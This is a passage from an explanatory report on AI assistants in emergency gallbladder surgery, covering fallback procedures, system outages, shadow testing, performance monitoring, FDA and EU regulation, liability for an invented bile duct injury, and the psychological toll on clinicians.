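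| 7. Record the event | Staff save the video and note the disagreement, and the overlay stays off | Inferred from advice by Cosma and colleagues |

Cosma and colleagues argue that surgeons should always be able to hide an overlay, see the clean video and record any disagreement with the AI. They also insist that AI must not replace the pause, duct imaging, a colleague's opinion or a switch to a safer operation.

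If the overlay only froze, the surgeon can continue without it after step 3, provided the critical view is complete. A disagreement between the surgeon and the software about a duct calls for more caution, because one of them is wrong and a second look by the same surgeon may not show which. Steps 4 and 5 add evidence independent of both.

A strict rule that surgeons pause whenever the software tested in Tel Aviv rejects a critical view would also interrupt about three in ten sound operations. Looking again for a minute would be tolerable at that rate, but taking an X-ray each time would be much harder to justify in unstable patients at night.

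The X-ray carries its own risk because the surgeon usually injects the dye through a small cut in the duct she believes to be the cystic duct. If it is actually the common bile duct, she has injured it, but a small hole is far easier to repair than a duct cut in two.

Partial removal avoids the dangerous area by leaving the part of the gallbladder nearest the ducts in place. For this woman it may be better than a long search for the critical view, because infection and low blood pressure make every extra hour under anaesthetic more dangerous. Converting to open surgery lets the surgeon feel the tissue, but the scarring remains, and surgeons who trained recently may have done few open gallbladder removals. No study seems to have tested the whole sequence, even in simulation.

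### When the whole hospital loses its systems

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many had to be repaired by hand. Mass General Brigham in Boston cancelled its non-urgent surgery and appointments for the day, and the university hospital in Schleswig-Holstein, Germany, cancelled planned operations but kept its emergency department open.

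*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully et al., 2025) reports signs of disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. The evidence came from scans of services visible from the internet, which could not show what happened to patients. CrowdStrike disputed the findings.

Hospitals coped partly by postponing work, which isn't possible for a patient with a dying gallbladder. Besides the AI overlay, a general outage could take away the CT scan, blood results and notes that the woman's surgeon would use to check the anatomy or estimate the risk herself. The fallback must therefore work without the network the assistant depends on. The hospital needs an X-ray machine and a camera that work on their own, printed drug charts, and a way to order blood by phone or messenger.

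ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, ranked poor preparation for a "digital darkness" event (a sudden loss of electronic systems and patient information) second on its list of health technology hazards for 2026, behind the misuse of AI chatbots. The ranking reflects expert judgement rather than a count of injuries, but there is evidence that hospitals are poorly prepared. Larsen and colleagues (2018), in *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, analysed 76 safety reports linked to record outages. In nearly half, staff had not followed a downtime procedure or had none to follow. Staff choose what to report, so this doesn't show how often procedures fail in general.

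No trial appears to have shown that downtime drills, the obvious remedy, reduce harm to patients. The best support is indirect and comes from Dresden, where teams that rehearsed a cardiac arrest during robotic surgery were still faster months later. This suggests that staff can retain a short sequence of physical steps. Working without records for eight hours is a different task that involves more people and paperwork.

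A useful drill would disconnect the network during a simulated emergency operation, without warning and at night. Observers could time how long the team takes to get blood, find the patient's allergies and obtain an image of the ducts. They should also note whether anybody keeps trusting a risk score or prompt that stopped updating when the network failed.

### Shadow mode and the decision to go live

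Before staff rely on an assistant, the hospital can run it in shadow mode on consecutive cases, storing its output but hiding it from them. Experts later compare the output with the recording of each case. They can count wrong labels, abstentions, delays and crashes on the hospital's own equipment, including crashes that would not show up in tests on videos the developer chose.

Cosma and colleagues place this shadow stage after tests of a fixed version of the software at other hospitals and on later cases, and before small live studies of how people use it. The version has to stay fixed because otherwise the shadow results would be for software the hospital no longer uses.

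The number of emergency cases limits what a hospital can learn. After 300 operations without a dangerous label, the true rate could still be about 1%. If only 75 of those patients had acute inflammation, the rate among them could be about 4%. A hospital that looked only at the total would miss this greater uncertainty about the patients for whom it most wanted help.

The hospital therefore needs to set its criteria for going live before it sees the results: the highest acceptable error rate, with a separate limit for inflamed gallbladders, and the number of cases needed to measure it. It also needs a rehearsed fallback plan. On current evidence, Cosma and colleagues would limit landmark overlays to research or closely supervised feasibility work, so a hospital that went straight from shadow mode to routine use would go further than they advise.

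### Watching for decline, and who may switch the system off

An assistant can become less accurate without a software fault if the hospital buys new cameras, treats sicker patients or changes how its surgeons dissect. Accuracy is hard to measure directly because nobody labels the correct anatomy in routine operations. Cosma and colleagues suggest tracking measures that the system can record by itself, including image quality, the spread of its confidence, how often it gives alerts and how often surgeons overrule it.

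Suppose an overlay has abstained in 10% of operations for a year, and the hospital does 60 operations a month. It should abstain in about 6 a month, and chance alone would rarely raise that number to 13 or more. If it abstains in 15 operations in the month after new cameras arrive, the cameras are a likely cause.

Such measures can miss a system that has started to make more mistakes but still reports high confidence. A fall in the rate at which surgeons overrule the system is also ambiguous, because the software may have improved or surgeons may have stopped checking it. Experts therefore have to review a random sample of videos as well. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 90% to 80%, they would need to review about 85 operations. If the hospital reviewed 20 a month, a drop of that size could go unnoticed for over four months.

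Updates need the same scrutiny. Cosma and colleagues want the model retested after every change, with more testing for larger changes. The CrowdStrike failure is a good argument for installing updates in one operating room before the rest.

During an operation, the surgeon or anaesthetist must be able to switch the assistant off at once without asking anyone. For the hospital as a whole, *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* recommends a governance committee with clinicians, AI experts and patients, and regular audits that can lead to an AI system being retrained or withdrawn. It also proposes a chief health AI officer who monitors the hospital's clinical AI and may phase out models that perform badly.

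A committee that meets monthly can't respond to a dangerous label at two in the morning, so it would be sensible to let the senior clinician on call suspend an assistant in every operating room. The committee would then have to approve turning it back on, separately from any legal duty to monitor the system. Suspending a gallbladder overlay by mistake would do little harm, because the overlay has not been shown to prevent injuries. Suspending automatic pumps across the hospital is riskier, because an anaesthetist must first be ready to take over the dosing for each patient already connected to one.

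## Legal duties and liability

Most recommendations about fallbacks, drills and monitoring are optional for makers and hospitals unless the law turns them into duties. It does this through regulators, who decide what a maker must show before selling a device, and through courts, which decide who pays when a patient is injured. Few courts have ruled on surgical AI, so lawyers mostly have to apply older rules about doctors, hospitals and products.

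### When software counts as a medical device

In the United States, a law passed in 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. The software has to meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns such as a continuous heart tracing.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and doesn't direct it.
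4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

In guidance dated 29 January, the FDA (2026) explains how it applies these criteria. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for the advice. The agency adds that automation bias increases when action is urgent.

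The law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single article from 2004. Newer evidence is mixed, since time pressure didn't make pathologists abandon correct judgements more often. But the FDA's conclusion doesn't depend on automation bias, because even a sceptical surgeon can't read how a model was validated when she has ten seconds to decide.

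The FDA's 2022 guidance dealt with automation bias and urgent decisions mainly under the third criterion. It also treated software that gave only one recommendation as a device. The FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. It also now accepts some risk scores.

Software must meet all four criteria to escape regulation, and the FDA has moved time pressure from the third criterion to the fourth. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* overlooks the fourth criterion when it concludes that the change to the third will let more software escape regulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulatory shift, which is closer to the text of the guidance.

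In the FDA's examples, software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke from routine facts can avoid device regulation, but the same software is a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The table applies the criteria to the assistants that might be used in the 78-year-old woman's care. The FDA has not ruled on these cases in the guidance, so the last column is an inference.

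| Assistant | Feature that matters | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder overlay | Analyses live video | Device |
| Blood pressure warning | Analyses a continuous pulse wave | Device |
| Trauma-room prompts | Use streaming vital signs for urgent decisions | Device |
| POTTER | Uses typed facts to estimate 30-day risk, but for an urgent decision | Unclear |
| Language model summarising old notes | Uses text from the record | Possibly exempt, unless it advises on an urgent decision |

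POTTER is the hardest to classify. The FDA would not regulate a planning score that estimates 90-day mortality after a lung transplant. POTTER's output is similar, but the woman's surgeon wants to use it for a decision tonight.

A surgeon who types the case into a general-purpose chatbot has even less protection. The SAGES white paper, *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, notes that regulators have not evaluated or authorised such systems for clinical decision support.

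### Clearance without a patient trial

Software can qualify as a medical device without anyone having tested it in a trial on patients. Most moderate-risk devices reach the American market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker compares the new device with a "predicate", a similar device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

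For an overlay, that evidence could consist of videos in which surgeons have outlined the anatomy, and tests of the software and display. The maker would not normally have to show that the overlay prevents bile duct injuries. If there is no suitable predicate, a low- or moderate-risk device can take the De Novo route instead and then serve as the predicate for later products. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical studies.

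This clearance system is defensible because a trial able to show that an overlay halves major bile duct injuries would need about 31,000 patients, and few companies could pay for one before selling anything. But clearance may rest on accuracy on recorded data, the lowest level of evidence, so a hospital shouldn't treat it as proof that patients benefit.

Clearance also gives the maker limited protection in court. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed an injured patient's state-law claims over a 510(k) device to proceed, partly because the FDA had reviewed the device for equivalence more than for safety. But in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that premarket approval blocks many such claims. The maker of an overlay that has only been cleared can therefore expect to defend its design before a jury.

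### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

In the European Union, the AI Act adds duties to those already imposed by medical device law. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess it. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, the vast majority of AI medical devices fall into this category.

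Article 14 of the Act, published by the European Commission as *Article 14*, requires makers to design systems for human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, detect malfunctions and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system safely.

Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers, here the hospital. The hospital must follow the maker's instructions and monitor the system. If the system may be dangerous, the hospital must suspend it and report the problem. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. At the woman's hospital, those people include the surgeon on call at two in the morning, who may not be the one who tested the overlay during the day.

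Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement, because people who know about the bias can still follow wrong advice, as the AI-trained doctors in the 2025 trial did. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on makers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Hospitals control much of that context, including workload and night staffing. Article 26 covers it only through general words such as "support".

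These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in listed fields, such as employment and education.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law.

Medical devices such as overlays generally have until August 2028 to comply, a year later than originally planned. Emergency triage software may be an exception, because the list of stand-alone systems also includes emergency patient triage. Software that ranks trauma patients by urgency might therefore have to comply by December 2027.

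Some overlays could avoid the new obligations for longer. Cuatrecasas explains that if a maker has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. This spares hospitals from suddenly losing working equipment, but also gives makers a reason to delay a redesign that would make the overlay safer.

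The rules may change again before 2028. The European Commission proposed a revision of device law in December 2025, and Taylor Wessing reports that it would apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. The association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, whose members have a commercial interest in device testing, warned against removing medical devices from the Act in this way in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), a press release of 30 September.

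### What the surgeon, the hospital and the maker owe

The SAGES white paper groups the risks of surgical AI by source: the system, the clinician using it and the institution deploying it. Its example of a system risk is software with 98% accuracy that fails to detect bleeding hidden by smoke. A user risk arises when a surgeon applies a score validated for planned hernia repair to an emergency trauma case. A deployment risk arises when a hospital has no audit to detect a decline in the system's performance before it harms someone.

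These sources only roughly match the three parties a patient might sue. For example, if a surgeon misreads an overlay because it shows doubtful and certain labels in the same colour, the error looks like hers, even though the manufacturer chose the display.

In a malpractice claim, the patient generally has to prove that the surgeon owed her a duty, fell below the standard of care and thereby caused harm. The standard is the skill and care that a reasonably competent surgeon in the same specialty would provide in similar circumstances, including a bleeding patient and a lack of time.

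According to the white paper, courts have held doctors liable for relying on wrong guidelines or diagnostic software, reasoning that doctors must verify critical information themselves. A surgeon who follows an incorrect overlay therefore cannot use it as a defence if a prudent surgeon would have recognised the mistake.

The standard of care can also change. A surgeon is hardly negligent today for removing a gallbladder without an overlay, because no overlay has been shown to reduce injuries. If good trials showed a benefit and most hospitals adopted the software, she might have to justify operating without it.

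A hospital has to choose suitable equipment, train its staff and maintain what it buys. It could be negligent if it uses an AI system not approved for the clinical setting, skips necessary updates or keeps a system that performs badly. In many legal systems it is also liable for the negligence of surgeons it employs.

Purchase contracts can add to the hospital's exposure. According to the white paper, suppliers may disclaim liability or include an indemnity clause requiring the hospital to cover the supplier's losses. A small hospital could then have to pay for errors in an algorithm it can't inspect.

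A patient can claim that the maker designed the software badly, tested it carelessly or gave inadequate warnings. The two TruDi lawsuits make claims of this kind. Many American states require proof that a safer design was feasible. For an overlay, a safer design could be one that shows no label when the image is poor.

In American law, the maker of a medical device usually has a duty to warn the doctor, not the patient. A warning in the manual such as "not validated in acute inflammation" can therefore protect the maker and leave the surgeon and the hospital to explain why they used the overlay anyway. That result is fair if they read the warning and ignored it, but harder to defend if the company's sales staff promoted the overlay for emergencies.

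### The new European rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Unlike the 1985 directive it replaces, it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The older rules still apply to an overlay sold before that date.

Liability under the directive doesn't depend on fault. The patient has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The maker can also be liable for a defect that a later update introduces, if the maker controlled the update.

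The directive may help patients most by making their claims easier to prove. Once a patient has made a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker doesn't comply. It must also presume a defect if the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only need to show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm. The maker can then try to rebut the presumption.

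The directive covers manufacturers and others in the supply chain. National law still governs claims that the surgeon operated carelessly or that the hospital failed to train her.

### Consent and credentials before an emergency operation

The white paper recommends that surgeons explain what the AI does in the operation, its particular risks, the reasonable alternatives, how they can override it and what training they have had. This could take half a minute for the woman with the inflamed gallbladder. Her surgeon might tell her that software will colour parts of the camera picture, that it can be wrong, especially when the gallbladder is inflamed, and that the surgeon makes every cut. To be accurate, the surgeon would also have to say that no study has shown that the colours prevent injuries.

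If the woman is too ill to decide and delay would endanger her, the law generally permits treatment she urgently needs. That clearly includes the operation, but the overlay is a less clear case because the surgeon can operate without it. A hospital could decide beforehand whether to use unproven guidance on patients who can't discuss it.

Consent doesn't excuse carelessness. A patient who accepts that software can fail has not agreed to a surgeon following it without looking.

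The white paper also suggests that hospitals consider certifying surgeons for specific AI tools. Training would cover the tool's known failures, the patients it suits and when to overrule it. A surgeon who used the tool without certification, and didn't tell the patient, might then have breached the duty of informed consent even if the operation itself met the standard of care. Some courts would require more, such as proof that a reasonable patient would have refused if she had known.

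Certification could be simple to enforce at night if the overlay stayed off unless a certified surgeon logged in. It also adds to the surgeon's legal risk, because after an injury the patient's lawyer can show the jury a certificate proving that the surgeon had learned to recognise the failure involved.

### How lay people judge doctors who overrule AI

In many American malpractice trials, a jury decides whether the doctor acted reasonably. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia and colleagues (2021) asked roughly 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose decision about a drug dose had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice.

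Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the AI's advice when it recommended standard care. They showed no similar favour to a doctor who rejected an unusual recommendation and gave standard care instead. This weakens the case for the common belief that standard care is always the safest course legally.

In a 2025 experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 adults to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Although the case concerned radiology, it is closer to a missed warning during surgery. The table shows the approximate share of participants who sided with the patient.

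| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was used | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI flagged it | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist got little or no protection from the AI having made the same mistake. When the radiologist overruled a correct AI, the share of people who sided with the patient rose by roughly 14 to 17 percentage points. A surgeon who knew these results would have a legal reason to obey every warning. If the software raised as many false alarms as the one tested in Tel Aviv, obeying every warning would cause many needless interruptions.

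The extra blame was smaller when participants also learned how often the AI raised false alarms. A hospital should therefore keep records of the AI's local error rates, because a jury that sees only one correct warning may assume that all the AI's warnings are correct.

Both experiments used short written cases. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate together, and many claims settle before trial, so the percentages don't predict verdicts.

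### One injured duct and three defendants

In this invented case, the overlay colours the woman's common bile duct as the cystic duct and suggests where to place the clip. Her surgeon accepts the suggestion without having completed the critical view of safety, then clips and cuts the duct. According to the manual, the developers tested the overlay mainly in planned operations. The hospital began using it in emergency operations without shadow testing and trained only its daytime surgeons.

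| Party | What the patient has to show | Likely answer | Evidence that could decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | A competent surgeon would not have cut without the critical view | Inflammation hid the anatomy, the patient was unstable and the overlay confirmed the surgeon's reading | The video and the opinions of other surgeons |
| Hospital | It introduced the overlay for emergencies without proper testing or training | The device was cleared, and a qualified surgeon was in charge | Purchase papers, training lists and test results |
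| Maker | The design or the warnings were defective, and this caused the injury | The manual gave the limits, and the surgeon could have rejected the suggestion | Test data, software logs and earlier complaints |

The claim against the surgeon is the most straightforward. She cut the duct, and under established guidance she should have obtained the critical view or changed the operation. Her written report may carry little weight, because surgeons in Tel Aviv usually recorded the view as achieved even when it was missing. The video is much better evidence, if the hospital saved both the plain picture and the overlay.

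Causation is the difficult part of a claim against the maker. The patient usually has to show a probability above 50% that the injury would not have happened without the defect. But most bile duct injuries before AI came from the same visual illusion, so the surgeon might have cut the wrong duct anyway.

Experiments on wrong advice could support either side. In the simulated primary care consultations, doctors often made the same mistake as the AI even when they couldn't see its advice, so seeing it would explain only about 29% of the mistakes, well short of half. In Hudes's written brain cases, physicians rarely made a harmful decision without misleading advice, so the advice would explain about 96% of the harmful decisions. Neither experiment involved surgery, and a court would also look at what this surgeon did and saw. If the log showed that she had been moving towards the correct duct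 until the label appeared, the case against the maker would be much stronger.

Different facts could shift the blame. If independent surgeons watched the plain video and agreed that the critical view looked complete, the claim against the surgeon would weaken. If the hospital had turned off a setting that hid doubtful labels, the hospital would bear more of the blame and the maker less.

Suppose a jury sets damages at $1 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the surgeon, 30% to the hospital and 10% to the maker. In some American states, each party pays only its own share. In other states, the patient may be able to collect the full amount from one party, which then has to recover the rest from the other two. If the purchase contract contains a broad indemnity clause, the maker may also be able to pass its $100,000 share on to the hospital.

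### Whether a surgeon can be the safeguard without time to check

According to the white paper, surgeons generally accept final responsibility for the patient. One good reason to keep it with them is that the surgeon is present, knows the patient and can stop the operation. Another is that excusing anyone who followed software would give surgeons less reason to check its advice.

Being responsible does not make the surgeon an effective check on the system, however. If an overlay shows a wrong label just before clipping in 1 of 200 operations, and surgeons accept wrong labels as often as they did in the Morais experiment (about six times in ten), they will accept one in about 1 of 330 operations. An engineer would have to add a second safeguard to a protective device that missed six faults in ten.

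American rules can also conflict. The FDA regulates urgent decision support as a device because clinicians have too little time to review it. In an injury lawsuit, a court may still ask why the surgeon didn't verify the advice. Regulation doesn't guarantee that somebody else has checked the software thoroughly, because 510(k) clearance may not involve a trial on patients.

In negligence cases, courts can allow for time pressure because they judge the surgeon by what was possible in the circumstances. They can also examine earlier decisions that people had more time to make. The maker had months to test the overlay on inflamed gallbladders, the hospital had weeks to train the night staff, and the surgeon had a few minutes before the operation to decide whether to switch it on.

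Leivaditis and colleagues warn against making surgeons solely responsible for failures that begin in software design, hospital deployment or regulation. They propose recoverability as the key safety measure once AI recommends or carries out actions. Recoverability means that a person can recognise a failure, interrupt the system and rescue the patient before the harm becomes irreversible.

By that measure, the surgeon in the invented case can fairly be held responsible for much of the injury, because clipping a duct is rarely urgent and she could have stopped, cleared the screen and called a colleague. An anaesthetist whose automatic pump suddenly delivers ten times the right dose has no time to do the same. If the patient's heart stops before anyone could have noticed the error, responsibility should rest mainly with the maker if it left out a dose limit, or with the hospital if it disabled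 one.

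## What a failure does to the clinicians involved

The surgeon treating the 78-year-old woman with the injured bile duct may have to operate on somebody else before morning, although lawyers may take years to divide the blame for the injury. Research on surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses gives some idea of what the surgeon and her team will go through. It covers ordinary complications, errors and cardiac arrests, so applying it to AI failures is an inference.

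### Distress after an adverse event

In 2000 Albert Wu introduced the term "second victim" for a health professional who suffers psychologically after care has harmed a patient. *Second victim syndrome in surgeons* (Bryan, Ketley and colleagues, 2026) describes two objections to the terminology. "Victim" may belittle what the patient and family went through, and "syndrome" makes a natural reaction sound like an illness. The first objection is especially strong after a preventable injury, because a patient could fairly resent hearing the surgeon who cut her bile duct called a victim too.

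Bryan and colleagues reviewed 36 studies. In the pooled surveys, 56% of surgeons reported anxiety after an adverse event, 54% reported guilt, and about half reported disturbed sleep. Results varied greatly between surveys, some of which had response rates as low as 10%. Surgeons who had been badly affected by an event may have been more willing to answer.

Questionnaires that screen for traumatic stress give much less consistent results.

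| Surgeons | Questionnaire and cut-off | Share at or above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 47 general and vascular surgeons, UK | Impact of Event Scale, 19 | 36% |
| 65 vascular surgeons, Canada | Impact of Event Scale, 24 | 31% |
| 167 surgical trainees, UK | Revised version of that scale, 33 | 14% |
| 52 gynaecological surgeons, France | Revised version of that scale, 36 | 12% |
| 292 orthopaedic surgeons, Netherlands | Trauma Screening Questionnaire, 6 | 0.3% |

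Differences in questionnaires and cut-offs probably explain much of this range, and a high score justifies a proper assessment but is not a diagnosis. The Dutch study also used a standard scale for anxiety and depression, and found anxiety in 8.3% of surgeons, compared with 6% of the general population, and depression in 4.8%, compared with 3.0%. That scale covers the past week, while most surveys cover how surgeons felt after the event. Both sets of figures make sense if distress is common but usually fades.

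Among 467 American urologists, 74% said the emotional effects lasted less than six months, but 13% still had symptoms after a year.

### Effects on later work

A clinician's distress can also affect the next patient. *The impact of perioperative catastrophes on anesthesiologists* (Gazoni, Amato and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 659 American anaesthetists about their most memorable catastrophe. Sixty-seven per cent believed that they had given worse care in the four hours afterwards, but only 7% got time off. Nineteen per cent said they had never fully recovered, and 12% had considered a career change.

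British figures are much lower. The Royal College of Anaesthetists' *Managing the aftermath and learning from perioperative cardiac arrest* reports that 4.5% of 4,374 anaesthetists said their most recent cardiac arrest had affected their ability to care for later patients. Over their whole careers, 30% of anaesthetists described a positive effect on their professional lives and 23% a negative one. The two surveys' results differ partly because a "most memorable" catastrophe is likely to be the worst of a career, whereas the team may have expected the most recent arrest.

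Clinicians seem to be affected much more when a failure is unexpected. In the college's registry of 881 arrests, the event affected the anaesthetist's later work in 6.4% of cases where the patient had been healthy or mildly ill, but in only 1 of 322 cases (0.3%) among the sickest patients. The woman's team might therefore cope better with her death from infection than with an injury nobody expected. Senior clinicians were not clearly less affected than junior ones. Several studies in Bryan and colleagues' review found more distress when surgeons thought they had made an error, though others found no such link.

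In the pooled surveys, 36% of surgeons reported lower confidence or self-esteem. About a fifth felt an urge to leave the profession, but that estimate is uncertain (7% to 44%) and doesn't show how many actually left.

Nurses are affected too, including those who made no decision. *Current status and influencing factors of the second victim experience and support* found that operating room nurses scored higher on psychological distress than on any other part of the questionnaire. In *The second victim phenomenon in Japan*, 30% of health workers directly involved in an event reported psychological distress, as did 25% of those who only witnessed it. A scrub nurse who watched the surgeon clip the wrong duct may therefore need almost as much support as the surgeon.

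### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people often blame an accident in an automated system on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early news coverage blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to accounts that leave out the people who designed the control room and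 ran the plant.

The woman's surgeon had more control than those operators, because she could see the tissue and nothing forced her to clip when she did. She had much less control over the other causes of the injury.

| What contributed to the injury | The surgeon's control |
|---|---|
| The maker tested the overlay mainly in planned operations | None |
| The hospital trained only its daytime surgeons | Little, though she could have left the overlay off |
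| The display gave doubtful and certain labels the same solid colour | None |
| Inflammation hid the ducts | Little |
| She clipped the duct without the critical view of safety | Nearly full |

Elish's argument is a good reason not to blame the surgeon for the whole injury, but it doesn't excuse the conduct in the last row of the table. A review that blamed only the software would be as incomplete as one that blamed only the surgeon.

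### Liability sinks

In the usual design for clinical AI, software makes a recommendation and the clinician either accepts it or decides without it. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the clinician then absorbs the legal liability, as a heat sink absorbs heat, without having had any say in how the software reached its recommendation. Lawton runs clinical AI for Bradford's hospitals and states in the paper's declaration of interests that he could become a liability sink himself.

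The paper compares this with Tesla collisions in which Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact. The comparison fits an automatic pump that suddenly stops better than it fits the overlay, because the surgeon can wait before clipping a duct. The comparison also fits a navigation system that misplaces an instrument near an artery hidden behind bone, since the surgeon can't check the position by looking.

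*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that a lawsuit harms the clinician personally and professionally even when the employer pays the damages, as it usually does. The argument for still holding the clinician responsible is that someone has to make the final decision, and whoever makes it should answer for it. Some doctors already expect to take the blame. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study in psychiatry, one doctor said a death after wrong AI advice would still be the psychiatrist's fault.

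Lawton and colleagues would prefer software that predicts the result of each option and leaves the choice to the clinician and patient. For this woman, the software would show the risks of both surgery and drainage, which POTTER can't do.

### What an AI failure may add

After an ordinary mistake, a surgeon can usually work out what she misread. But if nobody saved the AI's overlay, she may never know whether the software mislabelled the duct or she misremembers what it showed. More than half of surgeons in the pooled surveys kept going over the event in their minds, and being unable to find out what went wrong could make this worse.

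Clinicians may also find it harder to learn from an AI failure. In *Intraoperative adverse events among surgeons in Singapore*, 68.1% of 196 surgeons said they had taken something positive from an adverse event, such as new insight or more vigilance. Lawton and colleagues argue that clinicians will lose this way of coping if nobody can explain the AI's error, and so will suffer more. They offer no data, and the argument seems too strong. A surgeon doesn't need to understand the network's calculations to learn that it mislabels ducts when scar tissue pulls them together.

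If surgeons suffer most when they believe an event was their own error, an AI failure could be easier to bear, since a surgeon who blames the software may feel less guilt. Much depends on whether she thinks she should have caught the mistake. Surgeons in the Morais experiment accepted most of the wrong overlays, so following one is ordinary behaviour, but it can look careless when the recording is replayed, even to the surgeon herself.

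The closest evidence on equipment failure comes from resuscitation. *Identifying the needs and optimal support for healthcare professionals* cites earlier studies in which nurses felt more stress during a cardiac arrest if equipment failed.

Lawton and colleagues also expect clinicians to learn not to trust or use AI after a failure. This is plausible because about a fifth of surgeons in the pooled surveys avoided certain procedures, situations or patients after an adverse event. Avoiding an unproven gallbladder overlay would do patients little harm. But if clinicians also came to distrust a well-tested alarm, another patient could be injured.

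### Reconstructing what the surgeon could see

A fair review depends on what the hospital saves that night. Before anyone restarts or updates the system, staff should copy the video without the overlay, the overlay exactly as it appeared, the software version and settings, and the log of labels, confidence values and alerts. They should also check the video recorder's clock against the software's. If the two differ by three seconds, a label that appeared just after the surgeon placed a clip could seem to have appeared before it.

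At Three Mile Island, the automatic system had information about the cooling water that the operators couldn't see. Similarly, an overlay's log might record a probability of 0.5 for a label that the surgeon saw only as a solid colour. Reviewers should judge her by what was on the screen, and use the log to ask why the maker didn't show her that uncertainty.

The maker has to take part in the test because it may be the only party able to run the same frames through the same version of the software. It also has a stake in the result, so the hospital should keep its own copy of everything and have an independent expert watch.

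Hindsight is harder to remove, because once reviewers know that the surgeon cut the wrong duct, the warning signs look more obvious than they were. One remedy would be to show the video to surgeons who don't know the outcome, mixed with videos of uneventful operations. Each video would stop just before the surgeon places the clip. Half of the viewers would see the AI's overlay, half would see the plain video, and all would say whether they would clip.

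Suppose 12 of 20 surgeons would clip with the overlay and 5 of 20 without it (invented numbers). The mistake would look like one that many competent surgeons could make, and the overlay would probably have contributed, although chance alone would produce a gap this large about 5% of the time. If 12 of 20 would clip in both groups, the anatomy would be a more likely explanation than the software. Video can't reproduce the feel of the tissue or the pressure of operating at night, so this test should be only one part of the judgement.

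### Why staff may fear the recording

A recording can protect a surgeon, for instance by showing that the label changed a second before she clipped. It can also contradict her written report, as the videos did in most of the Tel Aviv operations that lacked the critical view.

Logs of ignored warnings are another worry. *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* reports that clinicians feared being sued if the record showed that software had flagged a patient and nobody had responded. In surgery, an overlay with many false alarms would log many warnings that the surgeon had rightly overruled, and any of them could look bad out of context.

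Clinicians also fear blame from colleagues. In *Barriers to adverse event and error reporting in anesthesia* (Heard, Sanderson and Thomas, 2011), anaesthetists played down most emotional barriers to reporting, but not this one. Some surgeons in Bryan and colleagues' review described departmental meetings about complications as accusatory and hostile. *Anxiety and Depression and Related Risk Factors in Italian Healthcare Providers*, a survey of 284 health workers, linked a punitive workplace to more anxiety and depression after an adverse event, though distress may also lead people to see their workplace as more punitive.

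Before they switch on an assistant, hospitals should decide who may watch its recordings, how long to keep them, and when managers may use them for discipline. Hospitals can't promise to keep the recordings secret, because a court may order disclosure and the patient has a strong claim to know what happened.

### Standing down and debriefing

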